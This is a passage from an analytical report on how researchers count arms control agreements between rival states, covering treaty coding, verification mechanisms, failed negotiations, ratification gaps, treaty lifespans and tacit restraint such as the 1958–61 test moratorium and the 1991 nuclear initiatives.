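Vaynman's rule yields three agreements and the thesis's rule yields two. The Tübingen data would include only the hotline agreement, because the others predate the Second World War. Only Versailles limits the size of forces, and it was not voluntary, so a dataset restricted to voluntary limits on force size would include none of these agreements.

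### How one treaty becomes many pairs

Vaynman's statistical work uses pairs of states (dyads), so she has to convert every multilateral treaty into pairs, and deciding which ones to include is difficult. In 1990, for example, 16 members of NATO and 6 members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The 22 signatories form 231 pairs, of which 96 (16 × 6) consist of states from opposing alliances and 135 consist of allies.

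A researcher could keep only the 96 pairs, since the treaty was a bargain between the two alliances, but this would drop Greece and Turkey, which were rivals although both were in NATO. Vaynman's argument that allies can be competitors supports keeping all 231, though this adds pairs such as Belgium and Luxembourg. A third option is to keep only the pairs on a list of rivalries, but the number of agreements would then depend on which list the researcher chose.

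The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an extreme case, with about 190 parties that form almost 18,000 pairs. If a coder enters it for every pair, almost any two countries are recorded as having an arms control agreement. India and Pakistan are not, at least through this treaty, because neither has joined. Coding large treaties this way can therefore record agreements for thousands of pairs that have no arms buildup to limit, and miss some pairs that are building up arms against each other.

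The date of an agreement also becomes uncertain. Britain signed the NPT in 1968, the treaty took effect in 1970, and France joined in 1992. A dataset might record the British–French pair under any of these years. For a base rate, 1992 is the most defensible, since the treaty did not bind France before then.

The number of pairs also depends on which parties count as states. The treaty list in SIPRI's yearbook (2023) names Taiwan as a party to the agreements it has ratified, although many countries do not recognize it as a state. Including Taiwan in a treaty with 190 other parties adds 190 pairs.

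Whatever the coder decides, pairs from the same treaty are not independent evidence. The 231 pairs of 1990 came from a single negotiation, and none would be in the data if it had failed. Wallace's critics raised the same problem when he split the world wars into many small wars.

### How coders record verification

Vaynman codes each agreement by its provisions for checking whether the parties comply. Some agreements have none, some have low-level provisions, such as reporting one's own forces or notifying the other side of an exercise, and some have high-level ones, such as on-site inspection. She also distinguishes information that a state hands over from information that the other side collects. The distinction matters because a state can falsify a report more easily than it can hide a missile from an on-site inspector.

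Most of the published figures on verification in AMC Data come from a research event in April 2026, where teams worked with the database for two days. The analyses were quick, and their figures sometimes conflict. Tefera and colleagues sort the 128 agreements into four levels. The highest is verified compliance, where inspectors can check what a state declares. The second is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves. The third is consultation, where a party can raise a concern but has no binding way to settle it. The lowest level, no oversight, is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

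*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts individual checks and finds 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements. Agreements with verification would then be about 24 per cent of the 128. If the two teams used compatible codings, self-reporting and consultation make up the remaining 36 per cent or so.

Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, find the same 99 mechanisms but place them in 33 treaties. The two teams may have treated protocols differently. The discrepancy is small, but both teams used the same database at the same event.

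The 40 per cent of agreements without oversight may be less of a problem than they seem, because some agreements need little checking. Each side can tell whether a hotline works, and a state whose soldiers are attacked with gas knows that the enemy has broken a ban on using it. Tefera and colleagues regard the absence of oversight as a political choice, and a fragile one. That is fair for a ban on secret stockpiles, which a cheating state can hide. One of the team's headings describes the figure as 40 per cent of all regulated weapons, but it is a share of agreements and doesn't measure how many weapons escape oversight.

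Tefera and colleagues also use the word "independent" inconsistently. They define verified compliance as checking by an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they place the INF Treaty in the era of independent inspection, even though the two rivals inspected each other under that treaty. Leklem and Maheshwari describe how some thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

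Rivals usually inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues report that the parties do so in 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty inspects them in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body does so in 21 per cent. Across two-party and multilateral agreements, international institutions account for only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms, so a reader who takes "verified" to mean "checked by a neutral party" will overestimate how common neutral checking is by a factor of about five.

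Institutions have a larger role when one state accuses another. Thirteen treaty provisions allow challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation, and 9 of them assign the inspection to an institution. The count does not show how often parties have used these provisions.

The opposite is true of satellites and other national means of observation. AMC Data contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with another party's observation and seven that forbid concealment. Leklem and Maheshwari find that all 17 are in two-party agreements. A coder who looked only for inspectors would miss these clauses, although the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on strategic arms relied on national means of observation to check compliance. States can also watch each other without any clause, and a dataset of treaty provisions cannot record that.

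Rather than assign levels, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, give each of 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100. They combine six variables:

- how many mechanisms the agreement has;
- how much access inspectors get;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or refuse them;
- whether the inspectors are a third party;
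- whether the agreement provides for national means of observation.

The first two variables are weighted 2.0 each, the next two 1.5 each, and the last two less. Users can change the weights with an online tool.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
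| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The top of the ranking is believable, but the bottom is less so. The Biological Weapons Convention scores higher than the Antarctic Treaty, even though the treaty lets observers enter any station at any time, while the convention has no inspections and only allows a member to complain to the United Nations Security Council. This is probably because the score adds up six variables, so broad written terms can offset a lack of access. Miars and colleagues note that the convention never acquired a verification protocol. The scores are also reported to two decimal places, which is more precise than this method allows.

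Agreements about high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those about low-risk weapons, but there are many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues attribute mainly to the politics of each negotiation. They think Washington and Moscow could agree on strict checks because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them from the other. Their sample is of little use for estimating how often states accept strict checks, since it appears to consist of the same 31 agreements, all of which have verification mechanisms.

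### When states signed them

Most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, as Coe and Vaynman noted, and more than half of those in AMC Data that verify compliance date from the 1990s. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The Soviet Union's collapse helps explain the 1990s peak, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1993 after many years of talks.

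The count of zero verified agreements for the 2000s depends on how inspections are coded. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA inspections, so a coder who counts inspections under existing IAEA arrangements would find at least one.

The start of the series is also open to doubt. The mechanisms in AMC Data run from 1959 to 2015, but inspectors worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s. Either the database omits the treaty or its coders did not classify those inspections as verified compliance. Vaynman's data include the treaty, so a chart of inspections based on them could begin four decades earlier.

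Better records explain some of the growth in the total. States had no common register of treaties until the League of Nations set one up after the First World War, so a compiler can easily miss a nineteenth-century promise to leave a strip of border unfortified. New weapons also explain some of it, since there were no ballistic missiles to limit in 1900.

Counting by pairs exaggerates the rise, because the number of states grew as empires broke up. The 51 original members of the United Nations formed 1,275 pairs, and today's members form more than fourteen times as many. A treaty joined by every member would therefore add far more entries to a dataset of pairs today than in 1945.

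## Counting proposals, failed talks and treaties that lapsed

A list of concluded agreements leaves out the attempts that failed. Governments usually go through six steps to limit arms by treaty: one government proposes a limit, they hold talks, they sign a text, each ratifies it under its own law, the treaty enters into force, and the parties maintain it until it expires or one of them leaves. An attempt can end at any step. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

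The success rate depends on where the counting starts. Suppose governments make 100 proposals, of which 40 lead to talks, 20 to a signed text and 15 to a treaty in force. The success rate is then 15 per cent counting from proposals, 37.5 per cent counting from talks and 75 per cent counting from signed texts.

Researchers have some data for every step, though the early steps have the least. Kreps starts from proposals and adds dates of signature and entry into force. Nelson's dissertation *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (University of California, Berkeley, 2013) follows talks involving the United States, including those that failed. For the later steps, Budlong's master's thesis *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021) measures how long Kreps's agreements lasted, and Andrew Reddie's dissertation *Governing Insecurity* studies whether states complied.

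| Step | Data | Where the data run out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Kreps, from 1945 | Offers that never became a recognized negotiation |
| Talks | Nelson, 1945–2010 | Talks without the United States, or with too few documents |
| Signature | Kreps; AMC Data; Vaynman | Secret agreements |
| Ratification | AMC Data | Political agreements, which need no ratification |
| Entry into force | Kreps | Limits that states observe without ratifying them |
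| Survival | Budlong; *Governing Insecurity* | Treaties too recent to judge |

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database is built around concluded agreements, so its records begin only after talks have succeeded, although the title of its data page mentions negotiations alongside rivalries and agreements.

### What counts as a proposal

Budlong reports that 29 of the 48 agreements in Kreps's dataset (60 per cent) entered into force. She does not say how many of the other 19 were signed, so the share signed could be from 60 to 100 per cent.

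The 60 per cent is probably too high for agreements between rivals. The 29 include Mongolia's declaration that it is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a United Nations Security Council resolution, and two groups of countries that coordinate controls on their nuclear exports. They also include American–British–Soviet talks on a comprehensive test ban, listed as entering into force in 1997. Those talks ended without a treaty, and the wider test-ban treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, so this looks like a coding error. Dropping the first four entries and counting the test-ban talks as a failure leaves 24 of 44, or 55 per cent.

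Kreps built the dataset to study legalization, meaning how binding an agreement is, how precisely it states its rules, and how far it hands decisions to an outside body. In the dilemma Kreps describes, a state that fears cheating has reason to want a more legalized agreement, but such an agreement also constrains the state itself. According to Budlong, Kreps found that an agreement is more likely to become binding if it builds on an earlier one. Successes therefore tend to come in series, so a base rate drawn from all the cases may overstate the chances of a first attempt to limit a new kind of weapon.

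Forty-eight is also far too few to be every offer one government has made to another. In 1986 alone, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan exchanged several. In January Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. In June he offered to accept laboratory research on Reagan's planned missile defence if both sides promised to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for 15 to 20 years. In July Reagan offered to stay for seven and a half years and proposed abolishing offensive ballistic missiles later. Gorbachev rejected this reply in September. A coder could enter these letters as four proposals or as one negotiation, and that choice would change the number of failures.

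If public offers count as proposals, propaganda can dominate the data. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed at the United Nations that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. Few people expected the offer to lead to a treaty, and he risked little by making it. Suppose rivals make 20 serious proposals and reach agreement on 10, a success rate of 50 per cent. If they also make 30 proposals only to embarrass each other, the rate falls to 20 per cent, although they are no less willing to limit arms.

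Removing insincere offers requires evidence about motives, which usually emerges decades later, if at all. Shortly before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union must give ground or be drawn into a race it could not manage. That private statement is good evidence that he wanted a deal. Nelson's coders recorded whether each side doubted the other's sincerity, which is easier to establish but does not show whether the doubts were justified. Some lopsided offers are also hard to classify. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes gaining an advantage as one purpose of arms control, and a government with that aim may be willing to sign its own proposal while knowing that the other side won't.

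### Talks that ended without an agreement

Nelson's dataset has 43 cases between 1945 and 2010. She counts a case as successful if the talks produced an agreement, whether a treaty or a political commitment.

| Talks | Reached agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35 of 43 | 81% |
| Two-party | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Multilateral | 19 of 22 | 86% |
| Nuclear weapons | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Conventional weapons | 5 of 7 | 71% |
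| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Sea and space | 3 of 8 | 38% |

Nelson gives the overall rate as 78 per cent, but 35 of 43 is 81 per cent. She suggests that multilateral talks do better because more governments have a stake in the result. With so few cases, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. The figures by subject come from even smaller groups. These groups overlap, because together they include 11 failures, but the dataset has only eight.

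An 81 per cent success rate is compatible with the claim that arms control is rare, because states may seldom start talks but usually reach agreement when they do. The rate also depends on how one divides up a long negotiation. Nelson lists the Geneva summit of 1985, the Reykjavik summit and the INF Treaty of 1987 separately. She also counts the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, which sought for 16 years to cut armies in central Europe and ended without agreement in 1989, separately from the successful talks on conventional forces that followed.

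Nelson does not name all eight failures, but the two summits and the force reduction talks appear to be three of them. Counting these three as early stages of the treaties that followed raises the success rate to 35 of 40, or 88 per cent. Her list has no separate entries for the 1964 American proposal to freeze missile forces or for the first INF talks, which collapsed in 1983. Adding these two failures to her original list lowers the rate to 35 of 45, or 78 per cent.

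Her definition of success is also generous, since it includes SALT II, the START II treaty of 1993 and the comprehensive test-ban treaty, none of which entered into force. If success requires a limit that entered into force, the rate falls to at most 32 of 43, or 74 per cent.

A larger problem is that the eight failures include only well-documented talks. Nelson excluded the rest, and failed talks are more likely to be poorly documented. Governments publish the text of a successful agreement and often have to explain it to a parliament, but they have little reason to mention a quiet conversation between two ambassadors that came to nothing. Reykjavik is an exception. Nelson notes that its transcripts, letters and memoirs make both leaders' positions unusually clear, even though they exchanged no formal drafts.

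Some arms control ideas are dropped before they reach the other side, so no dataset of proposals includes them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that advocates of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have reason to avoid looking eager, because a rival may then demand political concessions in return for an agreement, for example over Ukraine. A Russian official who wants to revive nuclear arms control would also have to overcome colleagues who prefer to save it as a bargaining chip. Weisiger thinks pressure from other states and international organizations can help, because neither rival then has to make the first move, though he expects the effect to be limited.

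Leaving out failures makes the success rate per attempt too high. If every failure in Nelson's data had one unrecorded counterpart, the true rate would be 35 of 51, or 69 per cent. With three unrecorded failures for each recorded one, it would be 35 of 67, or 52 per cent. Nobody knows the right multiple. Leaving out secret agreements would make the rate too low, but there are probably fewer of these than unrecorded failures, because a limit on arms usually requires orders to many people and leaves visible effects.

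It can also be unclear when talks have failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalogue for members of the United States Congress, describes a proposed treaty on material for nuclear weapons as stalled in a United Nations forum. Researchers could count it as a failure now or wait. The catalogue also reports that American and Russian officials failed in 2020 to agree on a short extension of New START. A dataset that ended in December 2020 would have counted those talks as a failure, but the two countries agreed on a full five-year extension under the next American president, and it took effect in February 2021.

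Talks can be useful even if they fail. The Congressional Research Service notes that formal negotiations were often one of the few channels between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Some governments may have kept talking for that reason, even though they didn't expect a treaty to be likely. This is another reason not to count every negotiation as a full attempt to reach one.

### Signed but not ratified

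In 2026, Sánchez García and colleagues measured the *ratification gap*, the share of a treaty's signatories that had not ratified it. They found that a few agreements account for most of the missing ratifications. The Arms Trade Treaty had the largest gap in absolute terms, at 33 signatories, or 25 per cent. The gap was 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty. It was 100 per cent for the Iran nuclear deal, which needed no ratification.

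The team then tested whether the gap depended on the number of verification mechanisms, whether there were mechanisms for compliance and disputes, and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. None of these design features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

Sánchez García and colleagues conclude from this that a treaty's design is of very little use in predicting whether states will follow through, and they point to domestic politics instead. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which they describe as the highest bar among democracies. They suggest that delay in China has more to do with strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They base this explanation on individual cases and earlier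 research, because their own test did not measure domestic politics.

The null result is weaker than it looks. If only a few agreements have a large gap, there is little variation for any design feature to explain. The test also covers only signed agreements. A government that refuses intrusive inspections will usually do so during the talks, so the agreement will never enter the data. Demands for inspections could therefore prevent many treaties without affecting the ratification of the rest.

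Domestic politics can also stop a treaty before signature. According to *The Ratification Premium* (2018), hawkish presidents find it easier than dovish ones to persuade the public that an arms reduction is safe, although a dovish president can close the gap by winning endorsements from well-informed figures. A president who expects a treaty to fail may not sign it, or may choose a different legal form. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of experts on nuclear arms control, notes that the 1972 limits on offensive weapons were set by an executive agreement, which required only a simple majority in both houses of Congress. The ABM Treaty of the same year needed two-thirds of the Senate.

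The figures also go out of date. Sánchez García and colleagues note that, in newer United Nations records, 25 of 143 states have yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 have yet to ratify the nuclear prohibition treaty. These shares, 17 and 22 per cent, are several points lower than in the database.

A treaty can have a small gap between signatures and ratifications and still not be in force. Most signatories of the comprehensive test-ban treaty have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all done so, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Both parties to START II voted to ratify it, so its gap would be zero, but it never took effect because Russia attached conditions that the United States did not meet. The date of entry into force is therefore more useful than the number of ratifications for calculating a base rate of arms limits.

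### How long the limits lasted

The main American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties on nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences had very different lives.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never | United States dropped its informal observance in 1986 |
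| INF Treaty | 1987 | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| START I | 1991 | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| START II | 1993 | Never | Russia renounced it in 2002 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 2002 | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2010 | 2011–2026 | Expired |

Six of the eight entered into force, and all six have ended, after between five and about 31 years. The ABM and INF treaties lasted longest, at around 30 years each. The United States left both by giving six months' notice, although the Deep Cuts Commission considers treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are difficult to leave. SALT I, START I and New START had fixed terms, so the difference between their durations and those of the ABM and INF treaties partly reflects what the negotiators wrote.

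Multilateral treaties that included both the United States and Russia have fared little better. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

The number of years a treaty was in force is a poor measure of how much it restrained anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush had intended to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty and signed SORT only because Russia insisted. Yet in a dataset that counts years in force, SORT's eight years are equal to eight years of the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missile.

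Budlong compared the 29 agreements on four features to find out which ones make agreements last, counting an agreement as long if it had lasted more than 24 years. Long duration was associated with the involvement of a nuclear-armed state, a body for settling disputes and, to her surprise, the absence of verification. She does not claim that verification shortens treaties, and her coding would make such a claim doubtful. She treats an agreement as still in force if a later one replaced or absorbed it, so SALT I and START I count as long, although they lasted 5 and 15 years. Treaties from the late 1990s and after count as short because they could not yet have lasted more than 24 years.

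Budlong suggests that future work use a hazard model, which would estimate the chance that a treaty ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The model can include young treaties, since each contributes the years it has completed. The six treaties in the table were in force for about 104 years in total and all have ended, so the risk of ending was a little under 6 per cent a year. Two ended by withdrawal, a risk of about 2 per cent a year. With only six cases, these figures are a rough guide.

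An agreement can also last while a party violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of it. Budlong reports that Reddie found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements without verification and in those with the most stringent inspections. So the agreements without verification that appear durable in Budlong's results may have survived partly because nobody could prove a violation.

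### New START after February 2026

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, Russia said it would still observe the warhead limits but ended the treaty's inspections and notifications. Someone coding a dataset could reasonably date the treaty's end to 2023, when it stopped working as designed, or to 2026, when it legally expired.

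For fourteen months between START I's expiry in December 2009 and New START's entry into force in February 2011, neither the United States nor Russia had the right to inspect the other's strategic forces. CENJOWS overlooks this gap when it describes the suspension of New START as leaving the two largest arsenals without a working verification framework for the first time since 1972. Inspections under New START had also been on hold since 2020 because of the pandemic.

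The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin publicly offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty then expired without a successor. If both countries have kept their forces below the old ceilings since then, a list of treaties in force would miss that restraint because it is unwritten.

### Signings and limits in force

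The number of treaties that rivals sign in a decade can rise while the number that bind them falls, or the reverse. The table uses the eight American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties above.

| Decade | Signed | In force when the decade ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 1 |
| 1980s | 1 | 2 |
| 1990s | 2 | 3 |
| 2000s | 1 | 2 |
| 2010s | 1 | 1 |
| 2020s, to October 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The 1970s had the most signatures, but by 1980 only the ABM Treaty was in force. In 2000 three treaties were in force, including the ABM Treaty, by then 27 years old. The zeros in the last row refer only to treaties that capped missiles, bombers, their warheads or missile defences. The two countries still have other agreements, such as those on their hotline and on the size of underground nuclear tests.

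Over a long period, the average number of treaties in force equals the number that enter into force each year multiplied by their average life. Six treaties entered into force in the 54 years from October 1972 to October 2026, about 0.11 a year, and they lasted 17 years on average, so slightly fewer than two were in force at a typical moment. If the same number of treaties each lasted twice as long, the average number in force would double. The 2021 extension of New START added five years of limits without a new treaty.

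Even this measure gives every treaty equal weight. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, notes that such agreements generally covered only one type of weapon or delivery system. In 2005 the United States and Russia had three treaties in force, but none limited short-range nuclear weapons. After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START still limited long-range missiles, but both sides could legally build the kind of medium-range land-based missiles they had destroyed three decades earlier.

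## Restraint without a written agreement

*Tacit restraint* means mutual limits on arming that rivals observe without a written agreement. Any limits that have outlived New START belong in this category. Rivals have also stopped nuclear tests, cut the output of bomb material and scrapped short-range warheads in this way. They usually discussed these limits and announced them in public, but the limits are called tacit because no joint text spelled out the rules. Vaynman does not count them for the same reason.

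### Bargaining by building

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three ways for a state to slow an arms race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly and negotiating. Their examples were races that did not end in war. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1987) defines tacit bargaining as trying to influence another state's choices through one's own behaviour rather than diplomatic exchanges. This differs from coercion because the result depends on what both sides do voluntarily.

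The physicist Richard Garwin proposed an ambitious version in 1985. The United States would put half of its nuclear forces out of action for a time, for instance by burying half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth and sending half its submarines to the Antarctic. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the change permanent if Moscow agreed.

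A unilateral gesture of restraint can work only on some rivals. Two states will race as long as each would rather build up together than cut back alone. Some states in such a race would most like both sides to cut back, while others want to build whatever the rival does. The two kinds look the same from outside because both are building. A state that makes the gesture is therefore partly testing which kind of rival it faces, and it falls behind if the rival wants to build regardless.

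The risk of restraint is easier to accept when rivals face the same choice repeatedly. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) describes the standard reasoning that states in this position can sustain cooperation by making it conditional, so that each expects retaliation if it cheats. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, apply the idea to a wide range of disputes and consider it especially relevant to maintaining treaties. No court can force a great power to obey an arms treaty, so compliance also depends largely on how each side expects the other to respond to cheating.

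Downs and colleagues give four reasons why signals between rivals can mislead. A rival may misrepresent its forces. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* page notes that the Soviet Union vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and an opponent who believed the claims would have built weapons to match ones that did not exist. Poor intelligence may lead a government to miscount a rival's forces. A government may also count correctly but misjudge what the forces are for. Finally, a rival's armed forces may do something their leaders never ordered.

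*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes *misperception*, which is imperfect observation of what an adversary does, from *mistrust*, which is uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities. Better satellites can correct a miscount of a rival's weapons, but they can't reveal its future preferences.

### One miscount in a matching sequence

Suppose that A and B each build 10 missiles a year, and that A moves first each year. A then builds only 6 as a gesture. B matches A's last move, a simple rule from Downs and Rocke's simulations, and A matches B's from then on. The right-hand columns show the same case, except that B's intelligence service counts 9 missiles in year 3, when A has built 6.

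| Year | A, accurate counts | B, accurate counts | A, one error | B, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 (B counts 9) | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

If their counts are accurate, the two states build 60 missiles in five years instead of the 100 they would have built without the gesture. One counting error raises the total to 75, though neither state has cheated and each believes it is only responding to the other. Each will keep building 9 a year, only one fewer than without the gesture, until one of them breaks the pattern.

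A could break it by building 6 again in year 4. If B also builds 6, A ends three missiles behind, the same as if it retaliates. But if B was not mistaken and means to go on building 9, A is six behind a year later. A has to decide without knowing whether B was mistaken.

A steady bias does more damage than one mistake. If B always counts one missile too many, it builds 7 in year 1, A matches with 7 in year 2, B builds 8, and so on. Both are back at 10 by year 5. Downs and Rocke built a perceptual bias into their simulation. They thought that assuming a smaller bias would be historically naive and that a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

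They also tried a more cautious rule, in which a state answers a cut with a smaller cut. In the example, B would respond to A's 6 by building 8, halfway between 6 and B's previous 10. If A then matches B, both settle at 8, and half of A's original cut remains. This rule protects B if A's cut is a trick, but if A is sincere, part of the cut is lost.

### The test moratorium, 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain also stopped. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organization CNA, points out that the offer suited Moscow well, since the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it, so that the laboratories would have more data if he decided to stop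 afterwards.

Eisenhower announced in August 1958 that American tests would pause from 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower overlooked the last two, and the moratorium held for almost 34 months.

The moratorium's terms loosened over time. The American pledge initially ran for one year and was then extended to the end of 1959. When it lapsed, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test, but the country continued to abstain. In August 1959, the Soviet Union pledged not to test for as long as the Western powers refrained.

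Meanwhile, as the two sides negotiated a permanent test ban in Geneva, the Americans were losing confidence that they could detect cheating. Data from the last American tests suggested that instruments could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5 as they had thought. They therefore wanted many on-site inspections. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, Khrushchev insisted on no more than three a year.

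American intelligence had concluded that April that the Soviet Union was probably not testing in secret, because exposure would do it too much political damage. In May, Robert Komer of the White House staff argued that the risk of secret tests was still growing. In the terms of *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, this was mistrust more than misperception, because nobody had miscounted a test but officials doubted they would detect a secret one.

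After Vienna, Kennedy looked for a way to end the talks that would leave Moscow with the blame. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding a device on 1 September. The United States followed on 15 September. Khrushchev said he had acted only because of Western threats of war over Germany (Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reproduces the news report). This may be partly true, since the Berlin crisis was then at its height, but he also had good reason to blame someone else.

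### The cutbacks of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson ordered a 25 per cent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, hoping that others would follow. He and Khrushchev then exchanged private messages about a joint step. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to "parallel actions" and promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. He also promised to produce less uranium-235, but would not say how much less, because that depended on the NATO countries' combined production.

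The two leaders made their announcements on the same day, 20 April. Johnson's new cut, spread over four years, brought the total American reduction to 20 per cent for plutonium and 40 per cent for enriched uranium, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev called the method "mutual example" and wanted to use it again. He wrote that if the United States withdrew some of its permanently stationed troops from West Germany, he would withdraw some of his from East Germany.

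The cutbacks were real on the American side, but the United States gave up little by making them. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr 2010), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in 1960 American officials believed the United States had ten times as much bomb material as the Soviet Union. By then it was producing enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, and it would probably have cut back anyway.

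It is hard to tell whether the Soviet Union kept its promise, because there was no inspection and the effect on total output was unknown at the time (Real Time 1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York* carries a contemporary report). The Soviet arsenal grew several times over in the next two decades, but this does not prove that Khrushchev broke his word, since he had promised only to slow production.

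### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar pledges. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed Gorbachev's pledges and added to them.

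These initiatives removed from service thousands of warheads of a type that no American–Soviet treaty has limited. Both governments had other motives. After Germany reunified, missiles with a range of about a hundred kilometres lost most of their purpose. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, and neither government wanted small, portable warheads scattered across the country's republics.

The United States carried out its pledges. American officials later accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate, but there were no inspections to settle the matter. In 2018 the Pentagon's nuclear review revived plans for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile and suggested that the United States might reconsider them if Russia cut its short-range arsenal. This was a conditional reply of the sort Downs and Rocke describe, though it came 27 years after the first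 move.

### A naval race that only looks restrained

In the naval race between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866, each side could see what the other was building. The politician Richard Cobden remarked that France could no more hide a warship under construction at Toulon than a great hotel in Paris. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), which compares this race with the Soviet–American one, finds that Britain and France made no attempt to negotiate limits.

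Defence spending nevertheless fell in both countries from 1847 to 1851, and in 1848 the British Parliament refused to raise income tax to pay for the militia. From the budgets alone, a researcher might record four years of mutual restraint. *To Arms Control or Not* attributes what restraint there was mainly to the poor return on further spending, and reports no sign that either side was making the other an offer. When the two navies did respond to each other, they built more ships. France began a large programme of armoured ships in 1860, and Britain started its own in 1861. Visibility was good enough for a *closed deal*, which each side checks by its own means, but neither government sought one.

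### Quick to make and quick to break

Gorbachev answered Bush's initiative in eight days, while START I took nine years to negotiate. This comparison overstates the advantage of acting without a treaty, because the initiatives covered weapons that neither army badly wanted. Still, not having a treaty text certainly helped, since Bush did not need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate or an agreement on how to count warheads.

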